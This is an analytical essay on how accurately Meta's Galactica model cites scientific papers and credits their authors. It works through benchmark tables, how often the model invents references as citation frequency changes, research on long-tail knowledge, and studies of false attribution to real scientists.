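The references also omit first names and initials. "Hochreiter" is rare enough to identify one person, but another example credits a paper on a collagen gene to "Lee", a surname that thousands of scientists share. The reference for ResNet, a well-known design for image recognition, ends in "He", after Kaiming He. For common surnames, only the subject of the paper could help the model tell one person from another.

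Galactica could have learned fuller names from the body of papers and from Wikipedia. The appendix to the Galactica paper includes an encyclopedia article written by the model, and the article's reference list has an entry for *Attention Is All You Need* with all eight authors in the right order. The model may not have produced these names from memory. The article's citations include years, which Galactica's own format doesn't have, so a program probably converted the citations afterwards and may have taken the authors from a database.

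### Choosing the right paper

Taylor and colleagues tested citations in three ways. The first used 644 machine-learning methods and datasets, each paired with the paper that introduced it. The model received a prompt such as "In this paper we use ResNet method", followed by the marker that opens a reference, and had to complete the reference. The second did the same for 110 concepts from other sciences. For the third, the researchers took 1,869 passages from preprints they had kept out of training, cut each one off just before a citation, and checked whether the model predicted the paper the author had cited.

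| Galactica model | Machine-learning concepts | Other concepts | Running text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 125 million weights | 7.0% | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| 1.3 billion | 18.5% | 45.5% | 15.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 32.0% | 60.0% | 23.0% |
| 30 billion | 44.7% | 66.4% | 31.5% |
| 120 billion | 51.9% | 69.1% | 36.6% |
| Best search system tested | 30.9% | 17.3% | 8.2% |

Guessing at random among millions of papers would score almost zero, so even the smallest model had learned something. The largest model beat every search system the researchers tried.

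The first two tests may have been easier than they look. The machine-learning pairs came from Papers with Code, a website that catalogues methods and the papers that introduced them, and Galactica's corpus included 13,430 documents from the same site. Taylor and colleagues say they tried to keep links to papers when they processed such material, so the model may have trained on some of the answers. Their two examples of concepts from other sciences are the Kozak sequence in genetics and the Breit-Wigner distribution in physics. These are named after Marilyn Kozak, Gregory Breit and Eugene Wigner, so each prompt contains the surname that the model has to produce. If many of the 110 concepts are like this, that would help explain the high scores in that column.

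The third test is closest to real use and has the lowest scores. It is also strict, because an author could often have cited any of several suitable papers. In the printed example, a passage on a technical problem in statistics, the model predicted Francis Bach's paper *On the Equivalence between Herding and Conditional Gradient Algorithms*. The passage had already cited another paper by Bach whose title also begins "On the Equivalence between", so the model may have relied partly on that resemblance.

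All three tests measure whether the model picks the correct paper. The correct answer includes a surname, but Taylor and colleagues don't say how they scored a correct title with the wrong surname. A perfect score would show that the model connects long short-term memory with Hochreiter, but not that it knows he is a computer scientist or which country he works in.

### Papers with one mention and papers with hundreds

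An average score can hide large differences between well-known and obscure work. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that the usual ways of testing language models obscure how the models do on rare knowledge. Taylor and colleagues did publish a breakdown by frequency. They trained a version of Galactica with 6.7 billion weights for the purpose and tested it on 1,705 methods and 4,735 datasets, grouped by how often the corpus cited the paper that introduced each one.

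| Citations in the corpus | Methods: correct | Methods: invented | Datasets: correct | Datasets: invented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 13.8% | 54.5% | 1.4% | 62.5% |
| 2–4 | 30.4% | 38.6% | 5.0% | 59.2% |
| 5–9 | 36.3% | 29.5% | 15.4% | 49.7% |
| 10–24 | 43.0% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 36.8% |
| 25–49 | 53.4% | 8.7% | 44.6% | 27.4% |
| 50–99 | 64.8% | 9.9% | 58.6% | 17.7% |
| 100–499 | 64.6% | 8.3% | 65.5% | 6.7% |
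| 500 or more | 78.6% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 6.1% |

"Invented" presumably means that no such paper exists. In the remaining cases the model named a real paper, but the wrong one.

For methods whose papers had a single citation, the model invented a paper four times as often as it named the right one. For methods with at least 500 citations, it named the right paper 78.6% of the time and never invented one. However, the percentages in that row are consistent with a group of only 14 methods, and with so few, a true invention rate as high as 19% would still have a one-in-twenty chance of producing no inventions. The trend over the whole table is much stronger evidence than the last row.

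Some of the correct answers for rarely cited papers may be good guesses. The researchers repeated the test with a format that identified each paper by an arbitrary code instead of its title, and accuracy on methods with one citation fell from 13.8% to 1.8%. A model can partly guess a title from the paper's subject, which titles often include, but it can't guess an arbitrary code. For methods with 500 or more citations, the two formats did equally well.

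The one advantage of codes was that the model rarely invented them. On methods with one citation, it invented a code only 3.5% of the time and named the wrong real paper 94.7% of the time. Taylor and colleagues chose titles because they were more accurate overall, and accepted that the model could make up a convincing one.

The results probably carry over to people unequally. Researchers whose papers have hundreds of citations should usually get credit for them, while those whose papers have two or three will often lose it to another real paper's author or to an invention. An invented reference has to end in a surname, so the model will tend to supply one that fits the subject, which is likely to belong to a real and fairly prominent researcher. Taylor and colleagues don't report which surnames appeared in the invented references, so this last point is a guess.

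They did measure whether the released models leaned towards popular papers. For each passage in the running-text test, they counted how often the corpus cited the correct paper and how often it cited the predicted one. They then compared the two sets of counts using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance:

$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{true}}(x) - F_{\text{predicted}}(x) \right|$$

Here $F(x)$ is the share of papers with at most $x$ citations. If 60% of the correct papers had at most 100 citations but only 40% of the predicted ones did, $D$ would be at least 0.2. Smaller models were more likely to choose popular papers. The distance shrank as the models grew, but some of this bias remained in the largest model. *RPDR* (2026), a paper on rare knowledge, describes general models as prone to a similar mistake, confusing rare facts with more popular ones.

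### Why a famous name is not enough

Citations are an unusual kind of fact, so research on ordinary facts is a useful comparison. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) gave general models trivia questions and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of each question and its answer. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The GPT-Neo family, which includes the 2.7-billion-weight model that BioMedLM was compared with, followed the same pattern.

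People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not harder in themselves. To test whether the number of relevant documents affects a model's accuracy, the researchers chose 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to them, which removed about 30% of the corpus, and trained a new model with 4.8 billion weights on the rest. The new model did much worse than the original on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on rare facts, so the deletion made little difference there.

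Kandpal and colleagues didn't test Galactica, but one of their findings is relevant to its knowledge of scientists. When the subject and the answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned the subject alone no longer predicted accuracy. To learn where someone was born, a model needs text that mentions the person and the birthplace together. Galactica's corpus must contain many references to Hochreiter, but they pair his name with a paper's title, so they would teach the model almost nothing about his life.

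### Wikipedia's biographies

Biographies in the corpus do connect people with the facts of their lives. English Wikipedia has well over a million biographies, although Taylor and colleagues don't count those in their copy. The 6 million Wikipedia documents average about 830 tokens each, so a million biographies of average length would total roughly 0.8 billion tokens, or a little under 1% of the corpus.

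The biographies mostly cover different people from the references. Wikipedia has articles on politicians, footballers, actors and murderers, whom scientific papers rarely cite, while most working scientists have no article. Galactica could therefore have learned more about the life of a footballer than about that of a chemist with 200 papers. The corpus also included the StackExchange site on the history of science and mathematics, where people ask who first proved a theorem or whether an anecdote about a physicist is true. It was one of roughly 40 StackExchange sites in the corpus, so it can't have added much.

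A model may not learn the facts about a person from a single biography. Other Wikipedia articles repeat the main facts about famous people, while a minor poet may appear only in her own article. Kandpal and colleagues found that questions with many supporting documents in Wikipedia also tended to have many in their web collections, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.91, where 1 would mean an identical order. If that holds for facts about people, Galactica's Wikipedia text was skewed towards the same celebrities as web text is, but repeated each fact far fewer times.

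Two of the scores that Taylor and colleagues report depend partly on knowledge of real people. One is from a BIG-bench task that asks whether a sentence about a named athlete is plausible. An item might say that Lionel Messi hit a home run, which is implausible because he plays football. The largest Galactica model scored 51.8%, where chance is 50%. OPT scored 48.8% and BLOOM 54.5%, so the task provides little evidence about the effect of a scientific corpus.

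The other is MMLU's "miscellaneous" exam, a general quiz that includes popular culture. Galactica scored 63.9% and Chinchilla 84.5%. The 20.6-point gap is nearly twice the gap in high-school biology, which is consistent with Galactica knowing less about celebrities and other everyday trivia. This is weak evidence, though, because many of the questions have nothing to do with people.

A fairly easy direct test would be to prompt Galactica for the field, nationality and best-known paper of scientists whose papers have about the same number of citations, half with Wikipedia biographies and half without. If it correctly gave the papers for both groups but the nationalities for only the first, its information about people's lives would have come mostly from Wikipedia. If it also gave some correct nationalities for the second group, it must have learned more about authors from their papers than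 the references suggest.

### Real authors, papers that don't exist

Scientists who tried the public demo in the few days before Meta withdrew it found that it cited real authors for research papers that don't exist, Vice reported. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, asked it about things he knew personally. He wrote on Twitter that every answer was "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". He warned of an era of "deep scientific fakes", according to AI Business' *Meta’s Galactica AI Criticized as ‘Dangerous’ for Science*.

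Black is well placed to judge answers about his own field, but the reports don't give the number of questions he asked, and nobody counted how often the demo's references were false. Experts probably find errors quickly because they tend to ask about specialised subjects, where the important papers may have only a handful of citations. In the frequency table, the 6.7-billion-weight model invented most often for papers with few citations. The largest model probably invented less, since Taylor and colleagues say that titles caused more inventions in smaller models.

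Before the withdrawal, LeCun wrote that Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, called this false. A model can often name the right paper and still be unreliable over a whole article. If one reference in ten were invented, and the errors were independent, an article with 20 references would have an 88% chance of containing at least one invented reference ($1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$).

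The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) reports that LeCun later compared Galactica to a driving assistant, a convenience that doesn't replace the person's own thinking. On that view, the writer has to check every reference. But the blog post *Generating research papers reveals our cliches* points out that the prose is so bland that a bored reader may not bother to check. The post adds that all large language models make up references, not just Galactica.

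False references contain some knowledge. A model has to have learned which names belong to computer vision to attach a plausible surname to an invented paper in that field, but it lacks a reliable record of what each person wrote. The plausible names also make the mistake harmful, because a reader who recognises a name has more reason to trust the reference.

### False credit in 75 texts

The 2023 study of memorised text by de Wynter and colleagues provides some numbers on false attribution. They tested nine models, including the version of Galactica with 30 billion weights. Each model produced 75 texts, from 15 prompts in each of five categories: scientific papers, blog posts, general-knowledge questions, passages from speeches and articles, and famous opening lines. The researchers used five plagiarism-detection services to look for copied passages, and human annotators checked for factual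 errors, faulty logic, poor writing and personal information.

By majority vote, the services found memorised text in 26.7% of Galactica's outputs, a lower share than for most of the other models and below the average of 39.8% for all nine. But Galactica had the highest rate of factual errors, at 73.3%. It made them in 40.0% of the scientific texts and 86.7% of the blog posts, which were on subjects such as growing up in the Dutch city of Leeuwarden.

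The "personal information" category covers email addresses, websites and the names of living people to whom a text wrongly credits work or claims. The main table gives Galactica 31.1%, the highest of any model, although the caption names OPT as the worst. The separate tables for the five categories give a different total:

| Type of prompt | Galactica texts with personal information | OPT texts with personal information |
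| --- | --- | --- |
| Famous opening lines | 5 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Scientific papers | 3 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Blog posts | 6 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Speeches and articles | 5 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| General-knowledge questions | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| All | 19 of 75 (25.3%) | 19 of 75 (25.3%) |

The first three rows alone give Galactica 14 of 45, which matches the published 31.1%, so the main table probably left out the other two rows by mistake. On the full count, Galactica ties with OPT, which the researchers also tested at 30 billion weights. Both are well above the average of 15.4%. ChatGPT had no such cases.

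The rates depend partly on the method. The researchers generated five texts for each prompt and kept the longest, which left more room for a name or an address to appear. Their detailed rules also count the names of existing people connected with the subject, unless the prompt led the model to mention them, so a correct mention of a living scientist might count as well as a false one. The rules don't separate wrongly credited work from email addresses and websites, so it's impossible to tell how many of Galactica's 19 texts gave someone false credit.

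Across the nine models, personal information was most common in the scientific texts, mostly next to titles, where authors' names normally go. Some texts also cited real papers for claims those papers don't make. Galactica had three cases there and OPT had seven. With only 15 texts from each model, that difference could easily be chance, though it might mean that training on millions of references helped Galactica credit living scientists correctly.
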